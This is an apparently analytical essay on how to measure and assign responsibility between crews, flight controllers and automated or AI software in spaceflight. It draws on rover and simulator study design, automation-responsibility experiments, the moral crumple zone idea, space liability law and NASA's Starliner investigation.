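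Nobody can repeat such an event with one party missing. Lightning struck Apollo 12 twice in its first minute of flight, and the data reaching mission control turned into seemingly random numbers. A flight controller happened to recognise the pattern from an earlier test. He realised that the trouble was in the equipment that processed the ship's sensor signals, and the readings returned to normal once the crew switched it to its second power source. He clearly seems to have made a difference, but the size of that difference depends on whether someone else would have found the answer in time. Restaging the event now wouldn't settle this, because the case is famous and many controllers would recognise the pattern.

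### Crewed and remotely operated missions as evidence

A rover repeats the same kind of work far more often than a crewed ship does. If Perseverance drove every other Martian day, its team could collect 196 drives planned with an AI model and 196 planned without one in a little over two years. The team could choose the method for each drive at random, so that neither was used only on easy ground. Engineers would still check every route, and a mistake would endanger only the rover. The Astrobee team has already made paired runs of this kind on the space station, though in those runs nobody had to rescue the robot from a situation its designers hadn't foreseen.

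Records of a rover's work are fuller in some respects, because people can direct it only through commands sent from Earth, and there are no pilot's hand movements to go unrecorded. However, the rover sends home only a small part of the data it collects about itself, and controllers request more when something goes wrong. The records may therefore be most detailed for drives that went badly, which makes those drives harder to compare with successful ones.

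Crewed flights provide a record of conversation between crew and ground, which rovers can't. During a docking problem on Apollo 14, the two sides exchanged 154 messages in an hour and 44 minutes. Wu and colleagues used timestamped transcripts to reconstruct who checked a switch, who suggested a cause and who proposed a remedy. But they had to limit this detailed work to six anomalies, five from Apollo and one from the space station.

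| | Crewed missions | Remotely operated missions |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition | Few urgent anomalies, each different | Many similar drives or manoeuvres |
| Records | Conversations between crew and ground, but little on what the crew saw or thought | Every command, but only part of the vehicle's own data |
| Experiments | Limited by the danger to the crew | Possible at the risk of losing the vehicle |
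| Best evidence for | How people and software share control from moment to moment | How people and software share planning |

Remotely operated missions are the better source of evidence about planning. But they can't replace crewed missions as evidence about control, because a rover has nobody on board who could take over from its software within seconds.

### Simulators and analogues

In a simulator, many crews can face the same emergency. Bienefeld and colleagues had 45 hospital teams treat the same simulated patient, whereas it would take 26 years for 45 urgent anomalies to occur on the space station, and all of them would be different. But the researchers then compared the better half of their teams with the worse half, which left only 22 or 23 teams in each group. Groups of that size are large enough to tell a rate of 10% from one of 50%, but telling 10% from 20% would take 392 teams,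 or almost 1,600 doctors and nurses.

Giving each crew several faults would reduce the number of people needed, but each extra fault adds less information than a fault given to a new crew, because a crew that handles one fault well tends to handle the others well. If 20 crews each face ten faults, and results from the same crew have a modest correlation of 0.1, the 200 events provide about as much information as 105 events from separate crews.

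Few experiments seem to have tested people working with autonomous systems in aerospace. Tokadlı and Dorneich searched for such studies published since 2019 and found 12 relevant publications.

NASA already runs demanding simulations to train flight controllers. In *Information Systems for Crew-Led Operations Beyond Low-Earth Orbit*, McTigue, Panontin and colleagues describe one in which a computer that transmitted sensor data failed. The trainees didn't grasp how serious this was and put off restarting it. To show them, the instructors then simulated a leak of toxic ammonia. Without the sensor data, the trainees couldn't tell which cooling loop was leaking, so they had to vent both, which would have damaged the station irreversibly and probably not saved the crew.

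This exercise is flawed as evidence about attribution because the instructors decided how much the delay would matter by adding the leak after the trainees had made their mistake. If they had chosen a different second fault, the same delay might have been harmless. A researcher would need to set the sequence of faults beforehand and give it to every team, with the diagnostic software switched off for some.

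A researcher also has to choose what the simulator should imitate. *Determining Simulation Fidelity Necessary for Evaluating Onboard Vehicle Capabilities and Crew Roles* (Wu, Parisi and colleagues, 2024) reports that most NASA facilities aim for physical fidelity, where the simulator looks and feels like the real equipment. Research on how crews respond to anomalies depends more on functional fidelity, where the simulated system behaves like the real one. For this research, a cardboard panel connected to an accurate model of a cooling system could be more useful than a perfect replica of the cabin connected to a crude model.

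The standard test of a training device, which the psychologist Dael Wolfle set out in 1946, is to train one group on the device and another on the real equipment, then compare how both perform on the real equipment. Nobody can run this test for a deep-space emergency, because no crew has faced one. Researchers can check a simulator against past anomalies near Earth, but they turned to simulators because there were so few of those anomalies.

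Earth-based analogues are places where people live and work under some of the conditions of a space mission. In NASA's Human Exploration Research Analog in Houston, small crews spend weeks in a mock habitat, and researchers can delay their messages to mission control. The crews are the right size for a Mars mission, which would probably carry four people, but they know they can walk out if the air supply really fails. Buckland and colleagues' slides also compare space missions with submarines, oil rigs and Antarctic stations in winter, where people face real danger and have to deal with breakdowns far from help. However, these teams can be much larger than a Mars crew, and the submarine on the slides' chart has 150 people aboard.

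Neither substitute can easily reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of. A simulator's builders must program how each part fails and how the failure spreads, so even its hardest faults are ones somebody already understands. Participants also know that something will go wrong, and they have usually trained recently. A Mars crew might meet its first serious fault months after leaving Earth, when much of its training has faded.

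Simulators are more useful for replaying a known event. Researchers could simulate the first hours of the 2013 cooling failure for 40 new teams, half of them with a diagnostic assistant and half without. If 18 of the 20 assisted teams saved the equipment and only 8 of the others did, the assistant very probably helped teams like these. The researchers still could not say whether it would have helped in 2013, because the controllers on duty might have saved the equipment without it, as 8 of the 20 unassisted teams did.

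## Responsibility: what people assign and what the record supports

After an accident, an agency has to say who was responsible, even if it has far too little evidence to measure anyone's contribution. It often can, because "responsible" has several meanings and some don't depend on who contributed what. Douer and Meyer list role, causal, legal and moral responsibility as the main kinds that philosophers and lawyers distinguish.

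Suppose an American capsule strikes a Japanese satellite while a pilot is testing its new navigation software. The software miscalculated the distance. The pilot's job was to watch the approach and take over if it went wrong, but her display had frozen and still showed a safe distance. A manager had known for months that the display could freeze and had approved the flight anyway.

| Sense of "responsible" | Question | Answer here |
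|---|---|---|
| Causal contribution | What made the difference to the outcome? | Mainly the software, which steered the capsule into the satellite |
| Assigned role | Whose job was it to prevent this? | The pilot's |
| Blame | Who did something wrong and deserves criticism? | The manager |
| Legal liability | Who has to pay for the satellite? | The United States, as the state that launched the capsule |

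These senses can overlap, since the manager also helped cause the outcome by approving the flight. But answering one question doesn't settle the others. A newspaper that blamed the pilot would be treating her role as proof that she had done something wrong.

### What people think they contributed

Perceived contribution is the share a participant or observer believes a party contributed. Douer and Meyer compared it with people's measured contribution in two laboratory experiments. In one, 60 students in Tel Aviv acted as quality inspectors. They judged from the height of a rectangle whether it represented an intact or a defective item, while a coloured square showed how an automated aid had classified it. Students earned one point for a correct answer, lost one for rejecting an intact item, and lost two for accepting a defective one. The rectangles were easy to tell apart for half of the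 students and harder for the other half. Each student did 100 trials with an accurate aid and 100 with a poor one.

In the other experiment, 30 students did only the hard task, with two accurate aids. One aid used the threshold that best suited the students' payoffs. The other flagged items at the slightest sign of a defect, so it caught almost every defective item but also flagged 65% of the intact ones.

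| Task | Aid | Predicted share | Measured share | Felt share (scale of 1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | Poor | 69% | 77% | 4.3 |
| Hard | Accurate | 12% | 46% | 2.5 |
| Easy | Poor | 87% | 85% | 4.9 |
| Easy | Accurate | 47% | 60% | 3.9 |
| Hard, other experiment | Accurate, suitable threshold | 12% | 43% | 2.3 |
| Hard, other experiment | Accurate, flags at the slightest doubt | 73% | 85% | 4.2 |

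Douer and Meyer's entropy formula gives the predicted share when applied to a perfectly rational person, and the measured share when applied to the students' actual choices. The felt share comes from the students' ratings of statements about how much they had relied on the aid.

The share students felt they had contributed and their measured share rose and fell together, with a correlation of 0.94 across the six group averages. Douer and Meyer conclude that the students judged their contributions quite accurately. That seems right for the groups, but six averages can't show whether any one student could estimate their own share. The students also learned after every trial whether they had been right, whereas a crew often can't find out.

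The ratings depended most on how good the students thought the aid was, and less on what they had contributed. Their opinion of an aid could also depend on which aid they had used before. Students with the easy task rated the poor aid 5.2 out of 7 if they used it first, but 3.1 if they had already used the accurate one.

Students also rated whether "a human remains responsible" when someone else uses the aid. With the hard task and the accurate aid, they gave this person 4.3 and themselves 2.5, but they were answering different questions. A student could think an inspector contributes little but is still responsible because inspection is her job. Douer and Meyer rescaled the answers and concluded that students judged others much as they judged themselves. But the dairy paper by Douer and colleagues cites this research as evidence that people assign more responsibility to others than to themselves.

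### Having a choice

In *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), 274 people oversaw a simulated delivery drone in ten critical situations. The screen always showed six actions, and an AI system let people choose from all six, four, two or one, depending on their group. People with one option felt less responsible for a crash than everyone else, but those with two felt about as responsible as those with six.

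In the last situation, every action led to a crash, so nobody could have prevented it. People who had a choice still felt more responsible than people who had none. But those with a choice had also made more mistakes in the earlier situations, which may have influenced their answers. Even so, an engineer who is asked to approve a single rover route may feel less responsible for it than one who picks from two equally bad routes.

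People seem to feel less responsible when they pass on someone else's order than when they give their own. In *Commanding or Being a Simple Intermediary*, participants rated their responsibility at 82% when they gave orders to a robot, 81% when they gave them to a person, and 56% when they only passed an order on. An astronaut who carries out Houston's instructions may therefore underrate her own part in the result.

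It is less clear that working with a machine makes people feel less responsible. *Check the box!* describes diffusion of responsibility, in which people feel less responsible for a task they share with colleagues or automation. Kirchkamp and Strobel (2019) had people decide how to divide money, sharing the decision with either another person or a machine, and found no difference in how responsible or guilty they felt. Both can be true, because sharing a decision may reduce people's feeling of responsibility equally with either kind of partner.

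### Watching someone else work

*Judging One's Own or Another Person's Responsibility in Interactions With Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2020) reports an experiment in which 30 pairs of engineering students repeated the hard inspection task. One student in each pair did the work while the other sat behind and could see the rectangles, the aid's output, the choices and the results. The predicted shares were again 69% with a poor aid and 12% with an accurate one.

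The two students in each pair generally gave similar ratings of how much the person doing the task contributed, but they explained bad results differently. Those doing the task tended to blame the aid's weaknesses more than their own, while the observers gave too little weight to the aid's abilities when judging the other student's contribution.

The dairy example comes from a real workplace. The control room receives an alert when a milk tank is empty, and the operator then starts a cleaning cycle. About once a month, a faulty sensor on one of the 30 tanks reports that the tank is empty when it still contains milk. If the operator starts cleaning, detergent ruins the milk, at an average cost of 5,040 shekels. Checking a tank by hand takes 15 minutes and costs 750 shekels if the alert was correct.

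Douer and colleagues calculated that even when the operator suspects a false alert, the tank is empty 99.775% of the time. The expected cost of obeying is then about 11 shekels, compared with 748 for checking. A rational operator therefore always obeys, so his calculated share of responsibility is zero.

The researchers then gave five people at the dairy a story in which an operator obeyed a false alert and the company lost 10,000 shekels. The dairy's own control-room operator thought that the man in the story had acted mostly correctly and had little responsibility. The shift supervisor held him fully responsible, and the finance chief, the quality manager and a production worker gave similar ratings. When the loss was only 2,000 shekels and the alert had come at a more plausible time, the supervisor, the finance chief and the quality manager became more lenient. The production worker did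 not, and the operator was lenient both times.

In another story, the operator doubted an alert, checked the tank and found the alert was correct. Three of the five still held him responsible for the delay. An operator at this dairy could therefore be blamed for obeying a false alert or for checking a true one.

The managers' judgement was not necessarily biased, though. In the story with the largest loss, the supervisor had filled the tank half an hour earlier, and a full tank lasts about four hours, so he could have told the operator that the alert was false. He said the operator should have called him. Douer and colleagues' calculation includes only two actions, obeying the alert or going to look, although a phone call might have cost less than 11 shekels. But the 30 tanks produce about 144 alerts a day, and the operator could hardly call about each one. Douer and colleagues had only five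 respondents and describe their evidence as anecdotal.

### Crew debriefings

None of these experiments involved astronauts, but they suggest which parts of a debriefing an investigator can rely on. A pilot may be the only source for what she saw, what she intended and when she began to doubt the software. Only Wilmore can explain why he judged Starliner stable enough to let go of the controls. But if he were asked what share of the docking was his, his answer might depend mostly on his opinion of Starliner's software.

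Flight controllers are partly observers of the crew, so an investigator can't simply use their account to correct the crew's. If the crew blames the software for a failed approach and the controllers blame the crew, each side's position may have led it to the wrong explanation. Interviewing the two sides separately and soon afterwards would at least show what each noticed before hearing the other's explanation. Questions should be about particular moments, such as which display the pilot was looking at when she took over. Investigators can often check an answer about when she took over against a log, but they can't check "I did most of it" that way.

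### What a record of contributions can settle

Ye (2026) argues in *When No One Owns the Judgment* that a complete record could inform decisions about accountability but not settle them, so investigators may still need such interviews. Ye's subject is contribution dissolution, the difficulty of separating human and AI contributions when the AI also influences goals, constraints and intermediate judgements. A record may show that an AI system suggested an idea, but it can't show whether using the idea was legitimate or who has to answer for any harm.

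One of Ye's examples is a researcher who uses a language model to find an objection to a colleague's paper she is reviewing. If she checks the objection and can defend it, it is hers in the sense that matters for accountability. If she submits it without understanding it, nobody vouches for it, though the record of where it came from could be identical in both cases.

A perfect log of the Starliner flight could show who first proposed restarting the thrusters and who sent the commands, but not whether the person who approved the restart understood the risk. A log can still rule out some accusations. If it shows that a pilot sent a command that never reached the thrusters, nobody can fairly blame her for failing to send it.

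Ye also warns that people may hide their use of AI if they would get less credit when it is recorded. Journalists in Chinese newsrooms often kept quiet about AI help because colleagues might think they were lazy. Astronauts, who already have reasons to hide injuries, might likewise avoid consulting an assistant that keeps logs if managers used the logs to rank them. Ye's short position paper relies on two illustrative cases, so it doesn't show how common this problem is.

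### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced the idea of a responsibility gap in a 2004 paper about machines that learn. He reasoned that we can fairly hold people responsible for a machine only if they can predict and control what it does. A machine that changes its behaviour as it learns may do things that neither its designers nor its operators could have predicted. The machine itself isn't a suitable target for blame, so there may be nobody we can justly hold responsible.

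Douer and Meyer use the same term for the difficulty of dividing causal responsibility between people and machines. Their formula addresses that difficulty but not Matthias's gap. Even if an investigator knew that the software had contributed 90% of the outcome, she would still have to ask whether anyone was to blame for that share.

One objection is that people who can't predict a machine can still decide whether to use it. If a manager launches a crew with software that nobody understands well enough, we can blame him for taking that risk, whatever the software then does. The objection works well for carelessness, but less well if everyone tested the software thoroughly, had good reason to trust it and still met a failure that nobody could have foreseen. It may then be right to blame nobody, though the crew's families could still deserve compensation.

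### The moral crumple zone

The opposite danger is that people blame someone who had little control. Madeleine Clare Elish described this in a 2019 paper as a moral crumple zone. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argued that a human operator can similarly absorb the blame for a failure, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

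Studies of cars offer some support. According to *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, people blame drivers even for crashes they could not reasonably avoid. In seven experiments with 2,668 participants, *Not in Control, but Liable?* compared people riding in driverless cars with passengers in ordinary taxis. Neither group could control the vehicle, but participants held the occupants of driverless cars more responsible when the vehicle injured a pedestrian.

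In *Who's to Blame?*, Meier, Wylie and Laham found evidence against a general tendency to blame the human. In three studies with 628 participants, they described people and machines that either followed or broke the norms of driving, medicine or military work. Participants blamed whichever party broke a norm, regardless of whether it was human.

These findings may be compatible, because a norm can demand more than a person can do. A driver who is required to watch the road at all times and take over within a second breaks that rule whenever the car fails too suddenly for her to react. People may then blame her without asking whether anyone could have followed the rule. The pilot with the frozen display is in the same position if she was instructed only to monitor the approach. To determine whether she is a crumple zone, an investigator should ask what an alert pilot could have done with the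 same display.

Meier and colleagues also found that blaming one party more led participants to blame the other less. Causal contributions don't have to trade off this way. If a collision required both a pilot and her software to fail, removing either failure would have prevented it, so evidence that the software failed doesn't reduce the pilot's contribution.

### Deciding in advance who answers

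An agency can avoid many of these disputes by deciding before the flight who will answer for each decision. During a NASA mission, for example, the flight director has the authority to decide what is necessary for the crew's safety, whichever controller or program suggested it. Ye proposes a stricter version, in which the named person must be able to explain the reasoning, endorse the result, respond to challenges and take responsibility for corrections.

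A spacecraft must meet NASA's human-rating requirements before it carries people. At least in the 2017 edition, these require that the crew be able to override automation manually, including an automatic abort, unless switching to manual control would itself cause a catastrophe. This lets the crew act when the software is wrong and Earth is too far away to help.

But an override is useful only if the crew knows when to use it and the hardware responds. Wilmore had manual control of Starliner and still could not move it forward until Houston restored some of its thrusters. An override can even create a moral crumple zone, because after an accident critics can always say that the crew should have used it, even if the displays gave no reason to.

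Space law can determine who pays for damage on Earth without determining who did what. Under the 1972 Liability Convention, a launching state owes compensation for damage its space object causes on the ground or to an aircraft in flight, even if nobody was at fault. A launching state is one that launches the object, procures its launch, or provides the territory or facility for it. When the Soviet satellite Cosmos 954 scattered radioactive debris over northern Canada in 1978, Canada could claim compensation without showing whether an engineer, a controller or a computer had made the mistake. The Soviet Union agreed in 1981 to pay three million Canadian dollars.

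For damage in orbit, the launching state owes compensation only if it or people it is responsible for were at fault. Japan's claim for its satellite would therefore need evidence of fault, such as the manager's decision to fly with a faulty display. If a software error that nobody could have foreseen had caused the collision, Japan might receive nothing. The convention also excludes damage to a launching state's own citizens, so an injured American pilot could not use it to claim from the United States.

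### Who was responsible for Starliner?

When NASA released the Starliner investigation report in February 2026, Administrator Jared Isaacman said, "While Boeing built Starliner, NASA accepted it and launched two astronauts to space." In a letter to staff that NASASpaceflight (2026) quotes, he wrote that "a considerable portion of the responsibility and accountability" lay with NASA. He also acknowledged that NASA had not fully understood the extent of Starliner's design compromises and inadequate hardware qualification. NASA had still chosen to fly, so this is a real case of the objection to Matthias, although the flight involved no learning machine.

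Isaacman could accept responsibility before engineers had finished explaining the thruster failures, and he didn't need to know how much Wilmore, Houston and the software had each contributed to the docking. The Space Review lists the investigators' three root causes, all of them organisational: NASA's hands-off approach early in the programme, Boeing's inadequate systems engineering, and a culture in which the wish for two companies to succeed led people to accept more risk. These findings show who has to change, but they don't assign NASA or Boeing a percentage of the responsibility.

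The money also does not show how Boeing and NASA should share the blame. Boeing has lost more than $2 billion on Starliner, according to New Space Economy, because it agreed to a fixed price. Such a contract generally makes a company bear its own cost overruns, whether or not it is at fault. NASA's inspector general separately questioned $127.9 million in payments to Boeing because NASA had authorised further flights too early.

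Roles were unclear during the mission. The Space Review reports that people felt they had to attend every management meeting because the decision on how the crew would return might be made at any one of them. NASA did not declare a mishap at the time, partly out of concern for the programme's reputation. Charlie Precourt, a former astronaut on NASA's safety panel, said that declaring one soon after docking would have made it much clearer who had the authority to decide. Naming the decision-maker in advance would have helped, whatever caused the thrusters to fail.

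It would not have told engineers what to repair. Ten thrusters failed on Starliner's first uncrewed flight in 2019, three on its second in 2022, and five on the approach with Wilmore and Williams aboard. After the 2019 flight, NASA reviewed its own role separately from Boeing's and identified ways to become more involved in the company's work. But according to Isaacman's letter, the investigations of both uncrewed flights often stopped at the direct cause or accepted a problem as unexplained, and sometimes got the direct cause wrong. NASA now says it won't fly another crew on Starliner until engineers have understood and corrected the technical causes.
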